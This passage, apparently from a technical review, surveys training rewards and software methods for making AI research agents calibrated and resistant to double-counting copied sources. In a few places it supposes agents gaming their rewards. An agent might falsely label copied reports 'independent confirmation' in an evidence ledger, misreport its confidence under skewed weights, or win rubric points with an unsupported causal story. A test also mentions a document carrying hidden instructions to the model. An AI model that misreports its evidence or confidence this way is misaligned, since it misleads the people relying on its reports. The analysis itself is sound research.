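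The paper's remedy adapts RLCR to search agents. Under the original formula, a right answer given with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong answer given with zero confidence, which might weaken the incentive to find the right one. The adapted reward keeps the two apart:

right answer: 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − q)²]

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. However, if an agent has probability p of being right, the confidence that maximises its expected reward is pβ₁ / [pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂], which equals p only if the two weights are the same. If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent with a 60 per cent chance of being right would do best by reporting 43 per cent.

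Across three small models, this training cut calibration error by up to 68 per cent while keeping accuracy competitive. The agents also became better at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones, which they couldn't have done just by lowering every confidence score. They trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and the improvement carried over to noisier web search. The tests used short questions with known answers, so they don't show whether such an agent would qualify the causal claims in a long report.

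Other papers change different parts of the training method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *CalibraRL* (2026), designed for retrieval-augmented generation, adds a reward for declining to answer, based on how reliable the model's other attempts at the same question were. It also keeps the reward for any wrong answer at −1 or below, so a model can't earn a positive reward by hedging a wrong answer.

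Two papers raise doubts about the Brier penalty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training can reinforce only the confidence levels that the model tries. A model that nearly always gives 95 per cent will seldom try 60, even when 60 would earn a higher reward. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a Brier term with rewards tied to chosen tolerances for error, and finds that removing the Brier term did little harm and sometimes helped. The Brier score may therefore not be essential, but this doesn't show that calibration rewards are useless, since the other rewards also depend on confidence.

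### Rewarding an agent for finding what is missing

An agent can avoid unsupported confidence by finding missing evidence as well as by admitting that it is missing. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SARL, which trains agents to do this. After the agent answers, the same model reviews its search in a fresh context. It lists the question's conditions, checks which of them the retrieved evidence settles, and judges whether the search is complete. If it isn't, the agent receives the review, searches again and revises its answer.

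For a search with n reviews, the reward is:

reward = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5 × review reward

The review reward depends on how the answer changed:

| Before review | After review | Review reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

An agent that corrects a wrong answer with two reviews receives a reward of 0.8 + 0.5, or 1.3, while one that abandons a right answer receives −1. The factor of 0.8 discourages repeated reviews, so the agent learns to search thoroughly the first time. After training, the agent works without reviews.

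In one of the paper's examples, the answer had to be a Catholic university. An agent with ordinary search training assumed that the University of Pennsylvania was Catholic and stopped searching. The SARL agent looked for the missing fact and found the right answer, Villanova University. The first agent's mistake resembles the one in the Aldmere report. In both cases, the agent made a convenient assumption in place of a missing fact, which left it no reason to keep searching.

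SARL's average score over ten sets of questions was 42.9 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for the best rival method trained on the same questions. The relative gain was about 4 per cent on questions that needed one fact and about 36 per cent on those that needed several. On the three hardest sets, which resemble deep research, SARL scored only 5, 26 and 10 per cent. All these agents were built on a model with 7 billion parameters.

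The reward does not measure confidence, and it depends on whether the answer is right, not on whether the evidence supports it. Lee and colleagues reward answers that stay right after a review, partly because the first answer often had incomplete support. But an agent that guesses right, searches again and still finds no supporting evidence would get the same reward as one that finds some.

### Forecasts as a training ground

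A forecasting agent has to weigh incomplete evidence, and its forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a training environment from 1,568 resolved questions on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. At each of several dates before the outcome, the agent can search a collection of 18.8 million news articles, but only those published by then. Search improved the Brier scores of all twelve models in the study, though none forecast as well as the betting market.

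The environment can also produce examples for a smaller model to imitate. Training on a larger model's research and forecasts lowered a smaller model's Brier score from 0.924 to 0.749. This score is the sum of squared errors over every possible outcome, so it ranges from 0 (best) to 2. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771, so the smaller model was worse than this baseline before training and only slightly better afterward.

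A later system from several of the same researchers learns from the outcomes themselves. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, reward each dated forecast as follows:

reward = −Σ (pₖ − yₖ)² + format term

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, where pₖ is the probability the agent gave to outcome k, and yₖ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. The format term only deducts points for invalid output. After training on 1,028 events, GLM-4.5-Air improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on new questions, and the outcome it rated most likely occurred 50.5 per cent of the time, up from 41.6 per cent.

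The researchers then separated the effect of better searching from that of better judgement by giving the articles each agent had found to models without a search tool. Articles found by the trained agent improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities, the skill an overconfident research agent lacks.

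AlphaBet also exposed a way for a sound reward to go wrong in practice. In a widely used training algorithm, called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues showed that the division can change which probability the training favours. In the limit of large groups, it replaces the true probability of each outcome, qₖ, with a target proportional to:

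qₖ / (standard deviation of the rewards when outcome k occurs)

Suppose an event is 80 per cent likely and the model's forecasts are all close to 80 per cent. Small differences between the forecasts change the reward about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the standard deviation of the rewards is also about four times as large. Dividing by it gives those cases about a quarter of the weight they would otherwise have, which moves the target forecast from 80 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), or 94 per cent. The target rises further as the forecasts approach it. In the experiment, agents trained with the division became too confident, although they picked the right outcome about as often. Their Brier score was worse, at 0.763 compared with 0.673 without the division, partly because they produced more invalid forecasts.

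### The evidence ledger

In both forecasting projects, the agent can carry a notebook from one date to the next. The notebook contains an evidence ledger, in which each entry records a claim, the outcomes it makes more or less likely, its date, whether later evidence has replaced it, and a note on its source. The agent is instructed to use this note to record when several reports trace back to one original. The instructions include the example "three articles, but all cite the same press release", which resembles the Aldmere case.

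A ledger like this would have preserved the information that the Aldmere agent's notes lost, but neither project shows that it prevents double counting. In Forecast-Dojo, the notebook improved the Brier scores of six of the twelve models and worsened those of the other six. Its clearest benefit was lower cost, with a median reduction of 24 per cent for the five proprietary models because they repeated less research. In AlphaBet, the agent trained with a notebook scored 0.630, slightly worse than the agent trained without one.

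These tests couldn't reveal much about copied reports anyway, because the researchers had removed near-verbatim articles and identical headlines from the news collection, so the agents saw fewer copies than they would on the open web. AlphaBet's format term checks that the notebook has the right structure and agrees with the forecast, but not whether the notes on sources are true. An agent could write "independent confirmation" beside all four rewrites of the press release and lose points only if its forecast got worse.

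AlphaBet's adaptation of a forecasting method called BLF, one of its comparison systems, has a more explicit instruction. It gives an example in which a new search result republishes an old report, and advises the agent to keep its probabilities unchanged and "not count the report twice". Without any training, BLF improved GLM-4.5-Air's score from 0.731 to 0.671. But BLF also averages four forecasts and has the agent revise a structured belief after each search, so the result doesn't show how much the advice contributed.

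### Training towards the exact answer

A reward based on outcomes is noisy because a careless forecast can turn out right. If researchers construct the evidence themselves, they can calculate the exact posterior and train the model to match it. One such approach is Bayesian teaching, which shows a model demonstrations of how to update its beliefs. Linlu Qiu and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2026 that it improves probabilistic reasoning.

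Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to copied reports in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. Their training comes closest so far to penalising double counting directly. Each example concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open. The prompt gives the prior probability, each source's record of right and wrong measurements, and a set of reports. Links between the reports show which contain a new observation and which only relay an earlier one.

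If a source has been right seven times and wrong once, one observation from it turns even odds into exactly (7 + 1) to (1 + 1), or 4 to 1. Relaying that observation any number of times leaves the odds unchanged. A second observation from the same source raises them to 12 to 1, not 16 to 1, because both observations depend on the same uncertain reliability.

The researchers trained the model on related versions of each example with the following loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

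loss = task + 4 × invariance + 2 × update + order

- *Task* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the exact ones in seven of the versions.
- *Invariance* penalises any change in the model's log-odds when the added reports contain no new relevant evidence.
- *Update* penalises the model if a new observation moves its log-odds by the wrong amount, including after a series of relays.
- *Order* penalises any change when the same observations appear in a different order.

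The invariance term does the most to prevent double counting. On its own, it would also reward a model that ignored everything after the first report, so the task and update terms train the model to respond to genuinely new evidence.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, and compared them with versions trained on the task term alone. After eight relays of one observation, the task-only Qwen model had moved by an average of 1.01 in log-odds, equivalent to going from 50 to 73 per cent. The version trained on the full loss moved by 0.09, equivalent to going from 50 to 52 per cent. Phi's movement fell from 1.11 to 0.12. The models' errors in responding to new observations fell by 41 and 44 per cent.

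Another test used pairs of reports with the same author and stated result, but one report repeated an earlier measurement and the other gave a new one. Models were scored on how strongly they responded to this difference, with 1 being a perfect score. The task-only versions scored 0.03 and 0.07, and the fully trained versions scored 0.78 and 0.77. So the training taught the models to tell copies from new evidence, rather than just making them less responsive to all reports.

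However, the comparison probably overstates how much the special penalties matter. None of the seven versions in the task term contained a relay, so the task-only models never saw a copy during training. Showing them copies with the correct probabilities might have removed much of the difference.

A larger obstacle is that every prompt correctly stated which report relayed which. The Aldmere pages don't give this information, except that the local paper mentions the press release. The researchers also measured each model's probability from its preference between "yes" and "no", so it isn't known whether the training would change what a model writes in a report.

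### Consistency among explanations

LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability of statements instead of pursuing goals. As Potash describes the design, one component proposes explanations of the data and another, the Predictor, gives each explanation a probability. The training objective penalises inconsistencies among these probabilities, and only the exact Bayesian posterior minimises it.

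Suppose the councillor asks whether his own town would save water by buying the same sensors. The Predictor can estimate the probability directly, or it can average over the possible explanations of what happened in Aldmere. Say it gives a 40 per cent chance that the sensors caused the fall there, with an 80 per cent chance of savings in the councillor's town if they did and a 10 per cent chance if they didn't. The average is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38 per cent. A direct answer of 70 per cent would be inconsistent with these estimates. A well-trained Predictor would give nearly the same answer by both methods.

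This kind of objective suits detailed stories because it applies to the explanations as well as the final answer. A Predictor would be inconsistent if it rated the full sensor story as more likely than the fall in losses alone, or if it gave each of three rival causes a 60 per cent chance when only one could be right.

A consistent model can still overrate a story throughout. If the Predictor gave the sensors a 90 per cent chance of being the cause, it could consistently give the councillor a 73 per cent chance of savings. Training is supposed to correct this by pulling the model towards the exact posterior, but that depends on the training data and on whether the system includes the replaced main among the possible causes. Potash's results for ordinary models don't show how well LawZero's training works.

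### Rewards for a good report

All these methods need a known answer, an outcome or a calculated probability to check the model against. A long research report seldom has one. Developers therefore often have a language model score each report against a rubric, a list of things that a good report should contain. The first version of DR Tulu, an open research agent from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from rubrics that changed during training.

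Rubrics let agents learn from questions that have no short answer, but they may also reward an unsupported story. A rubric for the Aldmere question might give one point each for stating the size of the fall, naming its cause, explaining how the cause worked and citing sources. The report about the sensors could score four out of four. A more honest report, which gave the size of the fall and said that no source established a cause, would score two. If the judge also rates readability, the sensor report will probably score higher on that too, because it tells a complete story.

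Adding a Brier penalty wouldn't necessarily make a calibrated answer score higher than an overconfident one. If a causal claim is 30 per cent likely to be true, stating it with 95 per cent confidence incurs an average penalty of 0.63, while stating it with 30 per cent confidence incurs 0.21. A bonus of half a point for a decisive explanation would outweigh the difference of 0.42. To apply the penalty, trainers would also have to know the true cause, which they don't for most questions worth researching.

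The problem lies in what the rubric rewards, which its writers can change. They could award a point for saying that the cause is unknown, deduct one for an unsupported causal claim, or require the judge to read the cited pages before awarding any points. But a judge that checks citations one at a time would still miss the double counting, which audits of finished reports also miss.

### Which of the three errors each method reaches

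Most of these methods penalise an error only if it harms a final answer that the trainers can score. An agent that counts one press release as evidence four times but reaches the right conclusion is penalised little, even though the same habit will lead it to wrong conclusions on other questions.

| Method | Overconfidence in a detailed account | Double counting | Inferred link stated as a finding |
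|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR and its successors | Yes, if the whole account is the answer that the trainers score | Only through the confidence of the final answer | Only through the confidence of the final answer |
| SARL | No, since the reward ignores confidence | No | Partly, when searching for the missing link changes the answer |
| AlphaBet | Only through the forecast | Only through the forecast, since nothing checks the ledger's notes | Only through the forecast |
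| Huang and colleagues' training | No | Yes, if the prompt states which reports are copies | No |
| Scientist AI, as proposed | Yes, when the probabilities conflict | Only if the posterior takes the shared origin into account | Partly, when the system considers rival explanations |

No published method appears to penalise unwarranted narrative coherence itself. To do that, a trainer would have to reward the model for giving a claim the same probability whether or not its evidence reads like a story.

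Huang and colleagues' invariance term suggests how. A trainer could give a model the same evidence in story order and in witness order, as Pennington and Hastie did with mock jurors, and add a penalty of:

(log-odds after story order − log-odds after witness order)²

The two versions would have to contain the same information. A phrase such as "which led it to" is evidence if it appears in a source, so the trainer couldn't add it to only one version. Training would also have to include stories with a well-supported causal link and penalise the model for doubting that link. Otherwise the model might learn to distrust every explanation, including those its sources had established.

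## Methods that weigh the sources outside the model

Engineers can try to train a model to combine evidence correctly, or they can leave that step to a separate program. The model reads each source and records what it finds, and a fixed formula turns the records into a probability. The formula gives a page no extra weight for telling a good story, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But its inputs must include how reliable the sources are and which of them are related.

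### One record per source

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, describes such a method, developed for a system that reads recorded conversations to explain outcomes such as why a sales deal was lost. The model reads each source separately and fills in four fields:

- *Hypothesis*: the answer that the source supports, if any.
- *Reliability bucket*: a coarse grade for the reading.
- *Rationale*: the model's reason for choosing that answer.
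- *Provenance*: where the evidence came from.

The grade depends on things software can check, such as the length of the source and whether the model gave a reason grounded in it. Wu doesn't ask the model how confident it is, because models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated.

For each grade, the designers use past cases to measure how often a source supports a claim that is true (α) and one that is false (β). A source that supports the claim then contributes log(α/β), its log-likelihood ratio. A source that could have supported the claim but didn't contributes log[(1 − α)/(1 − β)], which is negative. The program adds these up:

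log-odds of the claim = prior log-odds + sum of the contributions

This is the same as multiplying the odds by each source's likelihood ratio, so it is correct only for independent sources. To allow for dependence, Wu puts sources with a common origin into a block. In a block of k sources with correlation ρ, the program multiplies each contribution by:

1 / [1 + ρ(k − 1)]

The block then counts as the number of independent sources given by Clemen and Winkler's formula. Wu presents the discount as an approximation between full independence and perfect copying.

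Suppose an agent is checking whether Aldmere replaced an old water main last year. The local paper and the trade magazine say it did, but both rely on the company's press release. The regulator's report lists the year's major works and doesn't mention a new main. If each source reports 80 per cent of true claims of this kind and 20 per cent of false ones, the two press articles each add log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the log odds that the main was replaced, and the regulator's silence subtracts 1.39. The table starts from even odds and also shows the result if the regulator had confirmed the new main.

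| Correlation between the two articles | Their joint contribution | Probability, regulator silent | Probability, regulator confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.77 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 61% | 96% |
| Close to 1 (copies) | 1.39 | 50% | 94% |

The discount matters most when the sources disagree. If the articles are copies, the evidence is one source against another, and the right answer is 50 per cent.

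### Why a fixed number of votes is not enough

Many systems use a simpler rule. They add up the weights of the sources that support a claim and accept it once the total reaches a fixed threshold. Wu shows that the same total can mean very different things depending on how many sources the model read, and calls this problem *count-scale drift*.

In Wu's example, a claim has a prior probability of 20 per cent, and each source supports 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. If two out of three sources support the claim, its probability is about 39 per cent. If two out of six do, it is about 0.1 per cent, because each source that doesn't support the claim divides its odds by eight. A rule that requires two supporting sources accepts the claim in both cases. With more reliable sources, the probability falls even faster as non-supporting sources are added, because each one is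 stronger evidence against the claim.

Silence counts as evidence only if the source would probably have mentioned the claim. A page the agent never opened doesn't count as silent, so Wu warns that the drift may not occur in systems that retrieve documents. An agent would have to distinguish a regulator's list of works that omits the new main from an article that would not be expected to mention the main.

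Nobody has yet shown that the formula works better in practice. Wu's running system still uses weighted votes with hand-chosen weights, and the paper doesn't test the formula or the discount. In the paper's comparison of reading methods, the share of the model's answers that were right rose from 64.5 to 82.4 per cent when it read sources separately instead of all at once, but the share of right answers that it found fell from 60.7 to 45.9 per cent. The test had only 33 cases, and the readings weren't fully independent because the model also saw material from earlier sources.

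*LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, divides the work similarly. The model assigns each piece of evidence a likelihood and a "dependency key" that identifies items with a common source. The program keeps one item per group and combines the kept items. This is simpler than applying a discount, but it discards any information the other items add. Shao and colleagues measured this loss for a similar rule.

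### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

If pages don't disclose their origins, software can look for signs of copying in their claims. In 2009, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues noted in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* that false stories, such as a premature obituary of Steve Jobs, were already spreading between websites. That year, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed detecting copying by comparing sources' answers to many questions.

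Their method treats shared mistakes as much stronger evidence of copying than shared truths. Two careful sources often agree because both are right, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently when there are many possible mistakes. In the table, as in one of the paper's tests, a source is wrong 20 per cent of the time, each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 per cent of its answers.

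| Two sources' answers to one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.0004 | 0.160 | × 400 |
| Different answers | 0.360 | 0.072 | × 0.2 |

For example, two independent sources are both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2, and their wrong answers match only one time in 100, so they share a wrong answer with probability 0.0004. If one source copies from the other, they share a wrong answer whenever the original is wrong and the second source copies that answer, which has probability 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

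If the probability of copying is 20 per cent beforehand, ten shared right answers raise it to 61 per cent, while a single shared mistake raises it to 99 per cent. About 33 shared right answers would match one shared mistake as evidence of copying. A shared mistake is this strong only if it is unusual. If a question had only two plausible wrong answers, such as last year's figure and a common misprint, a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400.

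The method uses wrong answers to detect copying, but working out which answers are wrong depends on which sources copy, so it alternates between the two steps until the results stop changing. In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy most of their answers from a third. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. The method initially gives an 87 per cent probability that the other two sources are related, because they share three answers. That probability falls to 18 per cent once those answers are judged to be true. The method finds the right employer for four of the researchers, and for all five when it also estimates each source's accuracy.

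Dong and colleagues then tested the method on author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookshops. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. A simple vote got 71 per cent right. Copy detection raised this to 83 per cent, and further refinements to 89 per cent. The shops that others copied most were not especially reliable, and a vote among the ten most copied got only 58 per cent right.

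Copiers who vary their answers are harder to detect. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, a thousand crude copiers couldn't get one false answer accepted, but six copiers could if they copied only half of their other answers and made up the rest. Four were enough if they copied 80 per cent of their other answers from a source that was right about everything else.

A research agent also has much less data to compare than a bookshop database provides. Its five pages about Aldmere may share only a handful of facts, and if the press release is accurate, the four rewrites will have no shared mistakes to reveal the copying. But if all four misspell the chief engineer's name in the same way, that misspelling is better evidence of copying than their agreement about the fall in losses.

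### Counting independent sources and searching for more

Copying can also happen inside a system of agents. If several agents read one page and save notes about it, another agent may later retrieve those notes and count them as separate evidence. If it then saves its conclusion, the next agent may count that as further evidence, which compounds the error.

*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan et al., 2026) proposes correlation-aware memory arbitration (CAMA) to prevent this. A trained network sorts the retrieved notes into groups that represent separate pieces of evidence. A note can belong partly to several groups, and the grouping depends on the question, because two notes from one source may repeat each other on one question and complement each other on another. The network uses records of which notes were derived from others as a guide, but these records don't determine the grouping.

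Each group has a strength equal to the largest share of any single note that belongs to it, so adding copies to a group doesn't make it stronger. CAMA divides each strength by the total to get a share p, and calculates the effective number of independent sources:

N = 1 / (sum of p² over the groups)

If the Aldmere pages fell cleanly into two groups, the company's and the regulator's, each share would be 0.5 and N would be 1 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 2. If the network assigned half of the regulator's page to the regulator's group and half to the company's, the shares would be 2/3 and 1/3, and N would be 1.8.

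CAMA then searches again with a differently worded query, traces a note back to the note it came from, or stops. It stops when N is high enough and one answer is clearly ahead, or when it has used its three extra steps. Searching again can find more independent sources, which discounting can't do even when it correctly counts five pages as one source.

The researchers tested CAMA on collections of past conversations, to which they added copies of existing notes in the form of paraphrases and summaries. The table gives results on one benchmark, in percentages. The middle column shows a version of CAMA that ignored the records of origin when sorting the notes.

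| | Majority vote | CAMA without records in sorting | CAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when copies supporting a wrong answer were in the majority | 33.5 | 63.4 | 71.2 |
| Answer changed when researchers added copies | 44.8 | 13.8 | 7.8 |
| Right when the first search missed independent evidence | 4.9 | 34.2 | 36.2 |

When CAMA could not search again, its last figure fell from 36.2 to 15.3 per cent. Even the full system got nearly two thirds of those questions wrong.

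These results probably overstate how well CAMA would work on web pages. Lin and colleagues created the copies themselves and recorded the origin of each one. The version in the middle column could still trace notes through those records, and the researchers report no version that worked entirely without them, as CAMA would normally have to on the web.

### Scoring sources by their agreement

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use agreement to decide which sources to trust. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), splits the sources into two groups. A model summarises each group, breaks the summary into separate claims, and checks whether each source in the other group supports, contradicts or doesn't address them. A source therefore can't influence the claims used to score it.

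The score for a pair of sources is:

how often they agree on the same claim − how often their answers match on different claims

Subtracting the matches on different claims keeps sources from being rewarded for giving every claim the same answer. Two sources that contradict everything agree on every claim, but their answers also match across different claims, so they score 1 − 1, or 0. If half the claims are true, two well-informed sources that support those and contradict the rest score 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The program averages the scores each source gets when paired with each of the others, drops the sources whose average is below a threshold, and has the model write a new summary from the rest.

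In one test, each question came with five correct documents, one deceptive document and one that contained hidden instructions to the model. An ordinary summary gave the right answer to 25.1 per cent of the questions, and TTS to 72.3 per cent. In another test, four documents contradicted every claim. A majority-based score ranked those documents highest and led to 9.5 per cent accuracy, while TTS scored them near zero and reached 74.2 per cent. On 43 questions with mostly real web pages, TTS scored 65.9 per cent and an ordinary summary scored 46.3 per cent.

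TTS can fail on copies, because they agree claim by claim just as well-informed sources do. Suppose four rewrites of a press release support the same half of a long list of claims and contradict the other half. Each pair of rewrites scores 0.5. A fifth, independent page, whose answers are unrelated to theirs, scores 0 with each of them. Each rewrite therefore averages 0.375 across the other four sources, and the independent page averages 0. With the threshold of 0.06 used in the main tests, TTS would keep the four rewrites and discard the independent page, even if only that page was right.

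The mathematical guarantees for TTS assume that the sources are independent, which rules this case out. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates violate the assumption and recommend removing them first. They also accept that if ten sources make a claim and one contradicts it, agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the dissenting source. A designer can give more weight to sources with better reputations, but that requires information from outside the documents.

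The main tests don't show how TTS handles misleading copies, because four of the correct documents were paraphrases of one reference passage. TTS was rewarding agreement among copies that the researchers knew to be accurate. If they had paraphrased the false passage four times instead, the same scoring would probably have favoured it.

### Hidden origins, real corroboration and misreadings

A model can fill in a provenance field only with what a page discloses, which may be wrong. Kawada and Kellis found that models changed how much weight they gave a piece of evidence based on its claimed source, even when nothing verified the claim. A page that describes a company's figure as "independently measured" could therefore end up in its own block.

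Grouping sources too readily also causes errors. If the local paper and the trade magazine had each confirmed the new main separately, the right probability in the example would be 80 per cent, but treating them as copies would lower it to 50. Keeping one report per chain, as Metales and colleagues did, likewise made the judges reject some true claims. A designer who doesn't know how correlated the sources are has to decide whether grouping too much or too little would do more harm.

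The model's misreadings also distort the formula's result. Suppose three independent pages each mention the sensors and the fall in losses, but the model records all three as saying that the sensors caused the fall. With the reliability figures from the example, the formula turns even odds into 64 to 1, or 98 per cent. The model's readings of the three pages aren't independent of one another, just as the five runs in Hu and colleagues' vote weren't.

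Measuring the model's error rate on past cases doesn't fully solve this. If the 20 per cent error rate arises because the model misreads all three pages in the same way for one false claim in five, three supporting readings have a probability of 0.2 when the claim is false and 0.8³, or 0.51, when it is true. The odds that the claim is true should then be about 2.6 to 1, or 72 per cent. Wu's blocks could include a discount for shared misreadings, but only if the designers group sources by how the model reads them as well as by where they came from. A check for inferred links, like Hu and colleagues' monitor, could catch some of these misreadings before they reach the formula, but it also relies on a model's reading of the page.
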